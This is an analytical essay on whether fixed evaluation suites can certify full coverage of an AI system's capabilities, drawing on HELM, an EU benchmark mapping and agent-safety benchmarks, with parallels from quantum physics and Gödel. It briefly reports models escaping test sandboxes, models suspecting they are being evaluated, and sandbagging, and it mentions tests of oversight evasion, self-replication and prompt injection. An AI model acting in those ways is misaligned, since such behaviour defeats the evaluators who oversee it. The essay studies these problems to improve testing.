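# Whether a fixed set of tests can certify that an AI system's capabilities have been fully covered

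## What an evaluation suite tests and what a claim of completeness says

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and some governments now test them too. An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tests, with scoring rules, used to learn an AI system's capabilities. A capability here means something the system can do under some conditions of prompting, tools and effort, whether or not it usually does it. Testing matters because these capabilities emerge from training, and developers don't program them in one at a time. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify*, developers learn what a system can do by trying it, and sometimes miss things even then.

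Companies and governments base major release decisions partly on evaluation results, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce. A certificate of completeness would be a statement by a developer, an outside tester or a regulator that an evaluation suite adequately tests everything that needs testing.

### What goes into a suite

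The simplest tests are question sets, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers. They are cheap to run and repeatable, and they often replace tests that cannot be run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the standard example. Nobody can ethically run a trial in which an amateur builds a bioweapon with an AI's help. Testers can instead check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, and then debate how closely the exam result relates to the ability to build a weapon.

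In agent tasks, testers connect the model to tools, such as a command line, through surrounding software (called a "harness" or "scaffolding") and score whether it finishes a job. In one benchmark from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the job is to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the newest model's score as 89.6%. Anthropic also placed that model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for the older Mythos 5. Unlike the vulnerability score, which measures what a model can do, the sandbox figure mostly measures what it tends to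 do, so it would be a mistake to read 3.1% as the limit of its ability to escape.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for ways to make the system misbehave. They can adapt to the particular model, so the suite specifies their task but not the inputs. This flexibility makes the results harder to repeat. Bengio and colleagues note that the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what the team finds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes these exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a person could have used that content or could have got as far with an ordinary web search.

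Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people, try to establish that missing fact. Testers give people a hard or dangerous task and measure how well they do with the model's help, ideally compared with people working without it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a 2026 exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These impressions and estimates are weaker evidence than a measured comparison, and they suggest that the model saved a lot of time on plans that probably would not work.

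Large suites combine all of these. For biological risk alone, Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests.

### Two senses of "required"

A required capability is one that a suite must test for, either because the system needs it to be useful or because it would be dangerous. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations considering adopting one use them to see whether it can do particular jobs. A hospital may require a system to summarise patient records accurately, because the system would be no use otherwise. A regulator may require testers to check whether the same system can help make a nerve agent. This requirement applies to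 the testers, who hope the system lacks the capability.

Leading developers report both kinds of evaluation in one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, covers seven areas. One includes scores for coding, languages and healthcare, where higher is better. Another covers catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

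A suite may need to test a capability both because it is useful and because it is dangerous. Mozilla has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find and fix bugs in its Firefox browser, and a criminal would value the same skill for finding bugs to exploit. If a test wrongly suggests that a coding assistant cannot find bugs, the developer loses a customer, but if it wrongly suggests that a model cannot break into a power station's network, the developer releases the model with safeguards that are too weak. Most of the argument over completeness is therefore about dangerous capabilities.

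### Relative and absolute completeness

Testers work from a requirement list, the written list of required capabilities in force at a given date. Write R(t) for the list at time t, and T for the set of capabilities that a suite adequately tests. The suite has relative completeness at t when

R(t) ⊆ T,

that is, when every item on the list is among the things the suite adequately tests. This is a modest claim, and someone with the list, the tests and enough expertise can examine it item by item. It is also easy to make true by shortening the list. If the list is empty, every suite is complete.

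A suite is absolutely complete when M(t) ⊆ T, where M(t) is the set of capabilities that in fact matter at time t, whether or not they are on the list or anyone has thought of them. Since nobody has a full account of M(t) to check against, any argument for absolute completeness has to show that everything that matters is on the list, and that the suite adequately tests everything on the list. Tests can help establish the second claim but give very little help with the first.

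Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, separate testing for risks from claiming that every risk has been identified. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and their template is for arguing that a model's hacking abilities are too weak to matter. It breaks the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a means of harm and a target, and assigns tests to each one. The claim that the list of scenarios is complete needs its own support. The researchers doubt that anyone can draw up scenarios in advance for attacks unlike any already known, and for these they rely on monitoring after release and a procedure for revising the case.

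An invented example illustrates relative completeness. In March, a regulator's list names three capabilities: finding flaws in source code, writing programs that exploit those flaws, and tricking an employee into giving up a password. A suite has a good test for each, so it is complete relative to R(March). In June, the regulator adds a fourth capability, spreading from one machine to others across a network. The model, the tests and the March scores have not changed, but the suite is now incomplete. Its coverage, the share of the list for which it has tests, has dropped from three out of three to three out of four.

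If the wording of the March certificate was "complete relative to the March list", the certificate was correct and still is. If the wording was just "complete", meaning absolutely, whether it was correct depends on why the list grew. The model may already have been able to spread across networks in March, and the regulator had not thought of it. In that case the certificate was false when it was issued. Or the skill may have come to matter only in May, when companies began to give models access to their internal networks. In that case the certificate was true in March and stopped being true in May. Comparing the two lists can't show which of these happened, because the lists would be the same either way.

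### Five conditions for a certificate

For someone to act on a certificate of absolute completeness, five things have to be true.

1. Listing: the requirement list names every required capability.
2. Testing: every item on the list has a test.
3. Measurement: each test measures the item it stands for.
4. Absence: if the model fails the test, it lacks the capability.
5. Currency: listing, testing, measurement and absence all still hold on the day someone uses the certificate.

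An evaluation suite is complete relative to a list of capabilities if, as of the date on the list, it tests every listed capability, its tests measure those capabilities, and a failed test shows that the system lacks the capability. It is absolutely complete if the list also includes every capability the system has. Unless the list and results are current, either claim describes only the system as it was on that date.

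Testing is easy to check, since a reader can confirm it from the documents. Listing, measurement and absence correspond closely to three assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart say underlie any claim that tests have shown an existing model to be safe. These are that evaluators have considered every route to harm, that the tasks they set are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

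They also think the difficulty depends on who might do the harm. If the worry is a human criminal, evaluators need to think of every route that criminals would think of, which is demanding but may be possible. If the worry is a system acting on its own, the possible routes are no longer limited to those that people would think of. Their paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might notice biological threats that people miss and so would not have listed beforehand.

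In a rule-out test, a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. This inference is valid only if doing the dangerous thing requires the ability to do the test task. If there is another way to cause the same harm, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. Tests can also overstate capability. Bengio and colleagues observe that models often reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates the score.

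A claim of completeness can go out of date for several reasons besides a longer list of capabilities. Harnesses improve, so a model can do more next year than it did under test, even without retraining. Newer models can also reach the top of a test's scale (saturation), after which the score no longer shows how capable they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual remedy, which is to leave a buffer because developers cannot test continuously. Developers set a pass condition some distance short of the dangerous level, and measure the distance in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. This works only if warning signs appear early enough before the dangerous level, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no method yet predicts how large that gap will be, or whether there will be one. An outdated claim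 is more serious when a developer has published a model's weights (the files that make up the model), because nobody can recall the copies if the case for safety fails.

### What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

In a test for dangerous capabilities, a "pass" means that the model managed the task, which is the bad outcome. A pass is strong evidence of the capability, because a model that breaks into a test machine can break into similar machines, even if it fails in later tests. Models sometimes exploit loopholes in a test, so evaluators have to check that the success was real, which they can do by reading the record of the run.

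A failure alone does not show that a model lacks an ability. The model may have had a poor prompt, too few attempts or the wrong tools. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Elicitation is the effort to overcome such obstacles and bring out a model's best performance, and it can change results greatly. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a classic kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

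Much stronger models show the same pattern. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model went from 7.8% to 38.3% with much the same change. These games don't test for dangerous capabilities, but if a test meant to rule out such a capability had stopped at 7.8%, the result would have been recorded as reassuring.

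*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a view from the researcher Righetti that appears to reverse the asymmetry Barnett and Thiergart describe. Righetti holds that a model that fails a danger test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is a long way from helping a novice build a weapon. The two views are compatible because they concern different inferences. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with what a score shows about the model's ability to do the test task. A pass shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. Righetti is concerned with what the ability to do the task implies about the ability to carry out the dangerous act. If the act requires the ability to do the task, a model that can't do the task can't carry out the act, but a model that can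 do the task may still be unable to carry out the act. A developer who wants to infer safety from a failed test therefore needs to know both that the model really can't do the task and that the act requires that ability.

It is getting harder to infer P from the score with confidence. Anthropic found that its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security, the company thinks this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The finding is not evidence of sandbagging, but it removes one reason for ruling sandbagging out.

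A common response to these problems is to read scores as lower bounds. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, along with a conservative safety margin. The advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how wide the margin should be. At its lowest reasoning effort setting above none, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other, and nobody could have inferred the size of that gap from the lower score. Margins work best for models that are clearly weak. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses GPT-2, a model from 2019, as its example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It rates arguments that a system lacks dangerous capabilities as weak for systems that could automate half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some of those capabilities.

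## Measuring a suite against a written list

A coverage table is the usual way to check that every item on a requirement list has a test. The rows list whatever someone has decided needs testing, such as kinds of harm or situations in which people use a model. The columns list tests, or qualities that tests can measure. An assessor marks each cell that has a test, and coverage is the number of marked cells divided by the total.

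The percentage depends heavily on which rows and columns people choose and which questions they count as belonging in each cell. Both choices are matters of judgement, and the published tables show roughly how much the percentage changes when those judgements change.

### HELM and its fourteen empty cells

The best-known early table comes from Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), for which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models under the same conditions. Before then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests. The average model had results for 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. After nearly 5,000 test runs, the average was 96.0%.

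That figure counts models against scenarios. HELM's other coverage figure comes from a table of scenarios against metrics, which the team built from the top down. For the metrics, they listed 32 qualities that AI conferences study, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. They kept seven that they could measure from a model's outputs alone, without knowing how the developer built it or who would use it: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The 16 scenarios include answering questions that people typed into a search engine and summarising news articles.

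The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations of 16 scenarios and seven metrics, or 87.5%, and had sensible reasons for leaving out the other 14. Eight of these are in four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model only picks an option and so writes no text to score for bias or toxicity. The other six are in two summarisation datasets, for which the team did not measure calibration, robustness or fairness. They doubted, for instance, that adding typos or changing the dialect would give valid scores for long summaries.

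The same measurements can produce quite different percentages:

| Version of the table | Scenarios | Metrics | Cells | Filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 16 | 7 | 112 | 98 | 87.5% |
| Two untested metrics added | 16 | 9 | 144 | 98 | 68% |
| Robustness split into its two halves | 16 | 8 | 128 | 100 | 78% |
| Six scenarios with gaps removed | 10 | 7 | 70 | 70 | 100% |

Adding two metrics that nobody has tested lowers coverage from 87.5% to 68%, even though the tests stay the same. If the team had kept all 32 qualities as columns, the 98 filled cells would make up about a fifth of the table.

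The third row concerns HELM's robustness column, which combines two checks. One makes a harmless change to the input, such as a typo, and looks for answers that change when they shouldn't. The other changes the input's meaning and looks for answers that stay the same when they should change. The team ran the first check on 14 scenarios but the second on only two, because ready-made data existed for only those two. Twelve of the 14 filled robustness cells therefore cover only the first check.

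The last row should worry a regulator most. Anyone who drops the six scenarios with gaps gets a perfect score from 28 fewer measurements.

Liang and colleagues were unusually open about what they left out. Their list of omissions includes languages other than English, planning, and the use of models for spam and fraud. They covered tasks, kinds of text and varieties of English separately because covering every combination would have been impractical. As they point out, a table can therefore include both toxicity detection and text by marginalised groups even if no one has tested toxicity detection on that text.

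HELM was designed as a "living benchmark", with new scenarios, metrics and models added over time, and it outlasted the models of 2022. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes refusal rates, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, from a later HELM leaderboard that includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Refusal was not among the seven metrics of 2022, so the 87.5% applies only to the original table and not to what HELM covers now.

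### Six public benchmarks against an official list

HELM's team measured their work against a list they wrote themselves. A list that someone else wrote is harder to satisfy, and the European Union has supplied one. Its Code of Practice, which guides developers on complying with the EU's AI Act, names 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do) that bear on large-scale risks. In August 2025, researchers published a mapping of 194,955 questions from six widely used public benchmarks onto these 22 categories. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, supplied 115,700 of the questions.

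There were too many questions to read by hand, so the researchers used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort them. They instructed it to assign a category if the question tests for it directly, if a correct answer requires it, or if it is the question's main concern, and to ignore remote connections. They also labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand and compared the model's labels with their own. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

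| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing several kinds of input | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
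| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

The table omits some of the smaller categories. Each share is the average of the six benchmarks' own proportions, which keeps MMLU from outweighing the rest. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can belong to several categories. The three capabilities at the bottom of the table have no questions, and neither do two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

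Some of the large numbers come from the sorting rule. It counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so nearly 89,000 MMLU questions fell into that category, although they mostly test knowledge. Most of the 9,502 questions under "several kinds of input" only describe a picture or diagram in words, so a model that cannot process images might answer them.

The small numbers raise a different doubt. The AI model counted only 31 questions on hacking in the whole collection, so the sample of 597 had roughly a one in ten chance of including any of them. The agreement scores are therefore good evidence of how well the model recognises questions on facts and stereotypes, but almost no evidence of whether it would recognise a question on evading oversight. The zeros are probably still right. Exam questions, common-sense puzzles and tests for stereotypes are unlikely to include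 a test of self-replication, and the researchers argue that the zeros would remain even with a fair amount of sorting error.

A better objection from developers is that they don't use these six benchmarks to rule out catastrophic capabilities. For that they run their own tests, such as Anthropic's red-teaming and uplift trials for biological risk, which are not in the collection. The researchers chose the six because developers cite them most often in public documents. They accept that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but reply that evidence nobody else can see does little for public accountability.

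The reply is reasonable, but it shifts the question from what developers test to what they can show. The mapping supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a developer can't use scores on these benchmarks to show that it has tested for everything on the EU's list. The developer may have done that testing some other way, but the evidence would be in its private records, which the mapping doesn't cover.

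### Which risks benchmarks look for

Six benchmarks are also a small fraction of those publicly available. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly enough to include bias and privacy. They sorted the benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid whose axes are whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test for known knowns, which are documented risks, such as toxic language, that testers can check for with a prepared set of prompts. Another 33 deal with known unknowns, where testers expect a type of failure without knowing the form it will take. Several of these use programs that keep altering a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training) until a version works. Five deal with unknown knowns, which are problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers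 have overlooked, such as a model's loss of accuracy on data unlike its training data. Two found unknown unknowns, meaning behaviour that nobody had predicted. One of these used language models to write large numbers of new tests, and the other involved observing several AI agents as they interacted.

The last group contains only two benchmarks, partly because nobody can write a fixed test for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Once someone finds the behaviour and publishes a test for it, the next benchmark to include that test is checking for something already known. The two benchmarks stand out because they were built to search for new behaviours. It is more useful to compare the 170 benchmarks that check for something already described with the 35 or so that search, and that comparison shows that the field still leans heavily towards checking for known behaviours.

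These counts are rough, and Yu and colleagues describe them as indicative. They stopped collecting benchmarks when new ones no longer showed new methods, which is a sensible way to find every approach in use but doesn't produce a random sample. Team members coded the benchmarks by hand, and a colleague checked each one.

Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34%, have an explicit statement of which risks they cover. For the rest, anyone building a coverage table has to infer the row from the benchmark's questions, and another assessor may infer a different one. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to come with a section listing the risks it covers, the risks it excludes and the kind of use it assumes.

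### How much a filled cell holds

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools, by ten kinds of risk. Nine benchmarks mainly target risks from several agents interacting, seven target attacks on an agent's memory, six target autonomy, and six target privacy. Five target prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or email that take over the agent) and five target the misuse of tools. Four target harmful requests, four target misaligned goals, and three target harm to the agent's surroundings. None mainly targets robustness, such as whether an agent behaves as safely when the user rewords a request.

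Some of these fill the gaps in the EU mapping. RepliBench has 86 tasks on whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, and SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out sabotage while a monitor watches. The mapping found no questions on self-replication or evading oversight in six popular question sets, but specialists had already started to write public tests for both.

The marks in the table are again a matter of judgement. The first author read each benchmark's paper and recorded a risk as "primary" if testing for it was a stated aim, and "secondary" if some of the test cases only touched on it. Seven benchmarks have secondary marks for robustness. Together, the benchmarks cover nine of the ten risks if only primary marks are counted, and all ten if secondary marks are included.

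Three AI models then reviewed the finished table and suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the marks are, since the models saw the existing marks and may have been influenced by them. The 597-question check on the EU mapping was better in this respect, because people labelled the sample for themselves.

A mark is also a poor guide to how much testing is behind it. In all six benchmarks devoted to memory, an attacker plants something harmful. None tests the more ordinary failure in which an instruction such as "confirm before acting" can disappear when an agent's software condenses a working record that has grown too long. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after this happened. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes with a fixed set of tools, and six of them count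 only unsafe actions, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on those six.

The EU mapping leaves some categories with even fewer questions. The researchers grouped the Code's categories under four large-scale risks, and 844 questions fell under loss of control over AI systems. Of these, 813 came from the category for misalignment with human intent, and most of those are philosophy-exam questions about ethical theories. One question in the planning category, a puzzle about pushing a boulder across an eight-by-eight grid, counts as long-horizon planning although its solution takes only 16 moves.

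Two benchmarks in the same cell can also produce opposite results. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, two of which, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test for prompt injection. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every attack in AgentDojo succeeded and none in InjecAgent did. InjecAgent's result is based on 50 cases, so the true rate for these models could be as high as 7%, still far below 100%. An assessor with either benchmark would have marked prompt injection as tested, but whether they reported that the models could resist it would have depended on which benchmark they used.

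The four benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed about as well as chance would predict. Li and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the choice of benchmark decides the verdict, but it is weaker than that. The benchmarks cover three different risks, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that resists one to resist the others. Also, 10 of the 12 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, which leaves hardly any ranking to compare. The split within prompt injection is better evidence for their claim.

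### Why full coverage is still relative

A suite with one question for each of the 22 categories on the EU's list would have 100% coverage. Requiring a minimum number of questions wouldn't help much, as MMLU has 115,700 and none on evading oversight. An assessor needs a standard for what counts as an adequate test of each category. Such a standard is much harder to write than a list of categories, and it raises the separate question of whether a test measures the capability it is labeled with.

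A percentage also treats all cells as equally important. Yu and colleagues cite a collection of real chatbot conversations in which about 6% of queries involved sexual content and 0.05% involved self-harm. A table with a row for each would give them the same weight. Weighting rows by frequency would be worse for dangerous capabilities. Requests for help with a nerve agent are presumably very rare, but a regulator cares about them because of the harm one success could do.

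Even if every cell held tests that any expert would accept, the suite would be complete only relative to the list, because every row comes from it. Li and colleagues assembled their ten risks from published surveys, so a risk that nobody had written about could not have had a row and would not have appeared as a gap.

HELM describes the same difficulty with tasks, saying that nobody will be able to think of the full range until the technology exists to make people consider them. It could name planning as an omission in 2022 because researchers on human thinking had long studied planning. But HELM drew its tasks from conference programmes, which gave no reason to include escaping from a sandbox, something Anthropic now tests for.

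## How physics, logic and chemistry argued over completeness

Physicists, logicians and chemists have all had to decide whether a theory, a set of rules or a table left anything out, usually without a full list of what it should cover. They meant different things by "complete", and some of their longest arguments were about what belonged on that list.

### Einstein, Bohr and the wave function

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by its wave function, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. No wave function gives definite values to both a particle's position and its momentum (mass times velocity). By 1935 most physicists followed Niels Bohr in thinking that the wave function described everything there was to describe about the particle. Albert Einstein thought the theory left something out.

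Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (1935), in *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?*, separated whether a theory is correct from whether it is complete. They did not dispute the predictions of quantum mechanics. They held that a complete theory must at least contain a counterpart for every element of physical reality, and they proposed a test for recognising such elements. If someone can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system in any way, then something real corresponds to that quantity.

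Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen didn't claim that their test for what is real finds everything real. They didn't need it to, because one real thing with no counterpart in a theory shows that the theory is incomplete. To prove a theory complete, they would have needed a list of everything real.

The argument goes like this:

1. No wave function gives a particle both a definite position and a definite momentum. So either the wave function is an incomplete description, or a particle can't really have both at once.
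2. Two particles interact and then fly apart, one to the left and one to the right. Their joint wave function fixes the distance between them and the sum of their momenta, which is zero, but gives neither particle a position or momentum of its own.
3. If a physicist measures the left particle's momentum as p, the right particle's must be −p. If the physicist measures the left particle's position instead, the right particle's position follows from the known distance.
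4. The particles no longer interact, so nothing the physicist does on the left can really change anything on the right.
5. The physicist can therefore predict either quantity without disturbing the right particle. By the test, its position and its momentum are both real.
6. A particle can have both at once, so the wave function is an incomplete description.

The argument depends mainly on step 4. *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies two assumptions that the EPR paper makes there without drawing attention to them. One is that separated particles each have a real state of their own. The other, called locality, is that measuring one particle doesn't directly affect what is real about the other.

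Step 5 looks vulnerable too. Nobody can measure the left particle's position and momentum together, so nobody can make both predictions together. Einstein and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They argued that if two quantities are real together only when someone can predict them together, then what is real on the right depends on what a physicist chooses to measure on the left, and "no reasonable definition of reality could be expected to permit this".

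Einstein was unhappy with the paper, which Podolsky had written, and complained to Erwin Schrödinger that the formalism had obscured its main point. His own version of the argument uses only position. Suppose measuring the left particle reveals where the right one is. If the measurement didn't affect the right particle, that particle was already there. But its position wasn't specified by the wave function, so the wave function had left out a fact. Einstein concluded that physicists had to give up either the completeness of the wave function or the independence of distant objects.

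Bohr (1935) replied in the same journal five months later, under the same title. He thought the phrase "without in any way disturbing a system" was ambiguous. He agreed that measuring the left particle does not push the right one, but he held that the measurement has "an influence on the very conditions which define the possible types of predictions" about the right particle.

Bohr explained this with an apparatus in which two particles pass through two slits in a movable plate. By measuring the plate's momentum before and after, a physicist learns the sum of the particles' momenta and the distance between them. To measure the left particle's position, the physicist needs an instrument bolted to the laboratory. The particle passes an unknown amount of momentum to the laboratory, so the physicist can no longer use conservation of momentum to work out the right particle's momentum. Measuring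 the left particle's momentum instead causes an unknown displacement, so the physicist cannot work out the right particle's position. A physicist can set up the conditions for either prediction but never for both. Bohr concluded that quantum mechanics is complete within its scope, because it uses everything that measurements can unambiguously define.

Einstein and Bohr had different lists of what a complete theory must cover. Einstein's included facts about the right particle that held whatever anyone did on the left. Bohr's included only what some experimental arrangement could define, and quantum mechanics covered all of that. More experiments of the usual kind couldn't have settled the disagreement, since both sides expected the results to agree with quantum mechanics.

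### What Bell made testable

The dispute stayed like this until John Bell, in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (1964), asked what would follow if someone completed the theory as Einstein's argument suggested, by adding facts that physicists call hidden variables. He assumed that these variables determine each measurement result and that locality holds, so the setting of one instrument has no effect on the result at the other.

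He used a version of the two-particle experiment that measures spin. An experimenter picks a direction for each detector, and each detector gives +1 or −1. When both detectors point the same way, the results are always opposite. If the left setting can't affect the right particle, the right particle's result must have been fixed in advance for every direction, since a physicist could have predicted it by measuring the left particle in the same direction.

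Take three directions, a, b and c, and write P(a,b) for the average product of the two results when the left detector points along a and the right one along b. Bell proved that if all the results are fixed in advance,

1 + P(b,c) ≥ |P(a,b) − P(a,c)|.

To prove the inequality, let f be the fraction of pairs in which the left particle's fixed results for b and c differ. Because the right particle always has the opposite results, the left side of the inequality equals 2f. On the right side, a pair whose results for b and c are the same adds equally to P(a,b) and P(a,c). Only the remaining pairs can make these two averages differ, and each contributes a difference of at most 2, so the right side is at most 2f.

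Quantum mechanics predicts that P is minus the cosine of the angle between the detectors. If a and c are at right angles and b is halfway between them, P(a,c) is 0, and P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both about −0.71. The left side of the inequality is then 0.29 and the right side is 0.71. By the counting argument, P(b,c) implies that the fixed results for b and c differ in about 15% of pairs, but the other two averages require them to differ in at least 35%, so no set of fixed results can produce all three averages.

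Bell's simple inequality relies on perfectly opposite results when the detectors line up, which real equipment never quite delivers. Experimenters mostly use a version that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. It has two settings on each side, a and a′ on the left and b and b′ on the right, and combines four averages:

S = P(a,b) + P(a,b′) + P(a′,b) − P(a′,b′).

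Suppose again that all the results are fixed. The right particle's results for b and b′ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the two terms with a′ cancel and the two with a add up to 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the terms with a cancel instead. Every pair therefore contributes 2 or −2, and the average S must lie between those values. Quantum mechanics allows S to reach 2√2, about 2.83.

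Bell's paper had fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, according to APS's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*. Experiments began in the 1970s, and CERN, the laboratory where Bell worked, describes them as confirming quantum theory. Bell had written that the crucial experiments would change the detector settings while the particles were in flight, so that the two instruments couldn't exchange signals beforehand. Alain Aspect's group in France did a version of this in 1982, and S again came out above 2. Aspect and Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics with Anton Zeilinger for such work.

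The choice of angles mattered much more than the number of measurements. Bell gives a simple local model with predetermined results that agrees exactly with quantum mechanics when the detectors are parallel, opposite or at right angles, the only cases usually discussed. Experimenters could have taken a million readings at those angles without learning which account was right. At 45 degrees, his model gives an average of −0.5, while quantum mechanics gives −0.71. Someone had to work out what the two accounts predicted before experimenters could know which angles to test.

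The experiments rule out every theory that completes quantum mechanics with local hidden variables, but they don't show that the wave function is complete. In his opening paragraph, Bell mentions a hidden-variable theory that David Bohm had published in 1952. It reproduces the quantum predictions by letting the setting of one instrument affect a distant result, and a physicist who accepts it can still believe that the wave function is incomplete. The journalist Garisto writes that the experiments ruled out locality as well. Some physicists agree, while others keep a form of locality and give up the idea that unmeasured quantities have values. Bell's work therefore settled whether hidden variables could be combined with locality, but not the part of the 1935 dispute about what counts as real.

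### Gödel's two senses of complete

Logicians in David Hilbert's school at Göttingen had been asking a similar question, whether every logical truth could be derived from a set of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, had attended Hilbert's lectures and asked the same question about his own theory. The logician Kurt Gödel gave two answers within about two years, and they are easy to confuse because both concern "completeness".

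Gödel's completeness theorem, from his 1929 dissertation, is about statements that are true under all interpretations. For example, "If someone is admired by everyone, then everyone admires someone" is true whoever the people are and whatever "admires" means. Gödel proved that every such statement in first-order logic, the logic of words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some", can be proved from a short list of standard rules. There are infinitely many of these statements, but he didn't have to go through them one at a time because "true under all interpretations" has an exact definition.

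The incompleteness theorems are about formal systems for the arithmetic of whole numbers. Here, a system is complete if it can prove or disprove every statement in its language. Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, proved that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic is complete in this sense. This doesn't conflict with the completeness of the standard rules of logic, because those rules can derive everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but the axioms leave some statements open.

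A formal system must have a mechanical way to decide whether a given statement is an axiom, according to *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Without this condition, Gödel's theorem would fail, because someone could declare every true statement of arithmetic an axiom. The resulting system would be complete but useless, since nobody could tell in general which statements were axioms. The theorem also requires the system to include enough arithmetic. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms.

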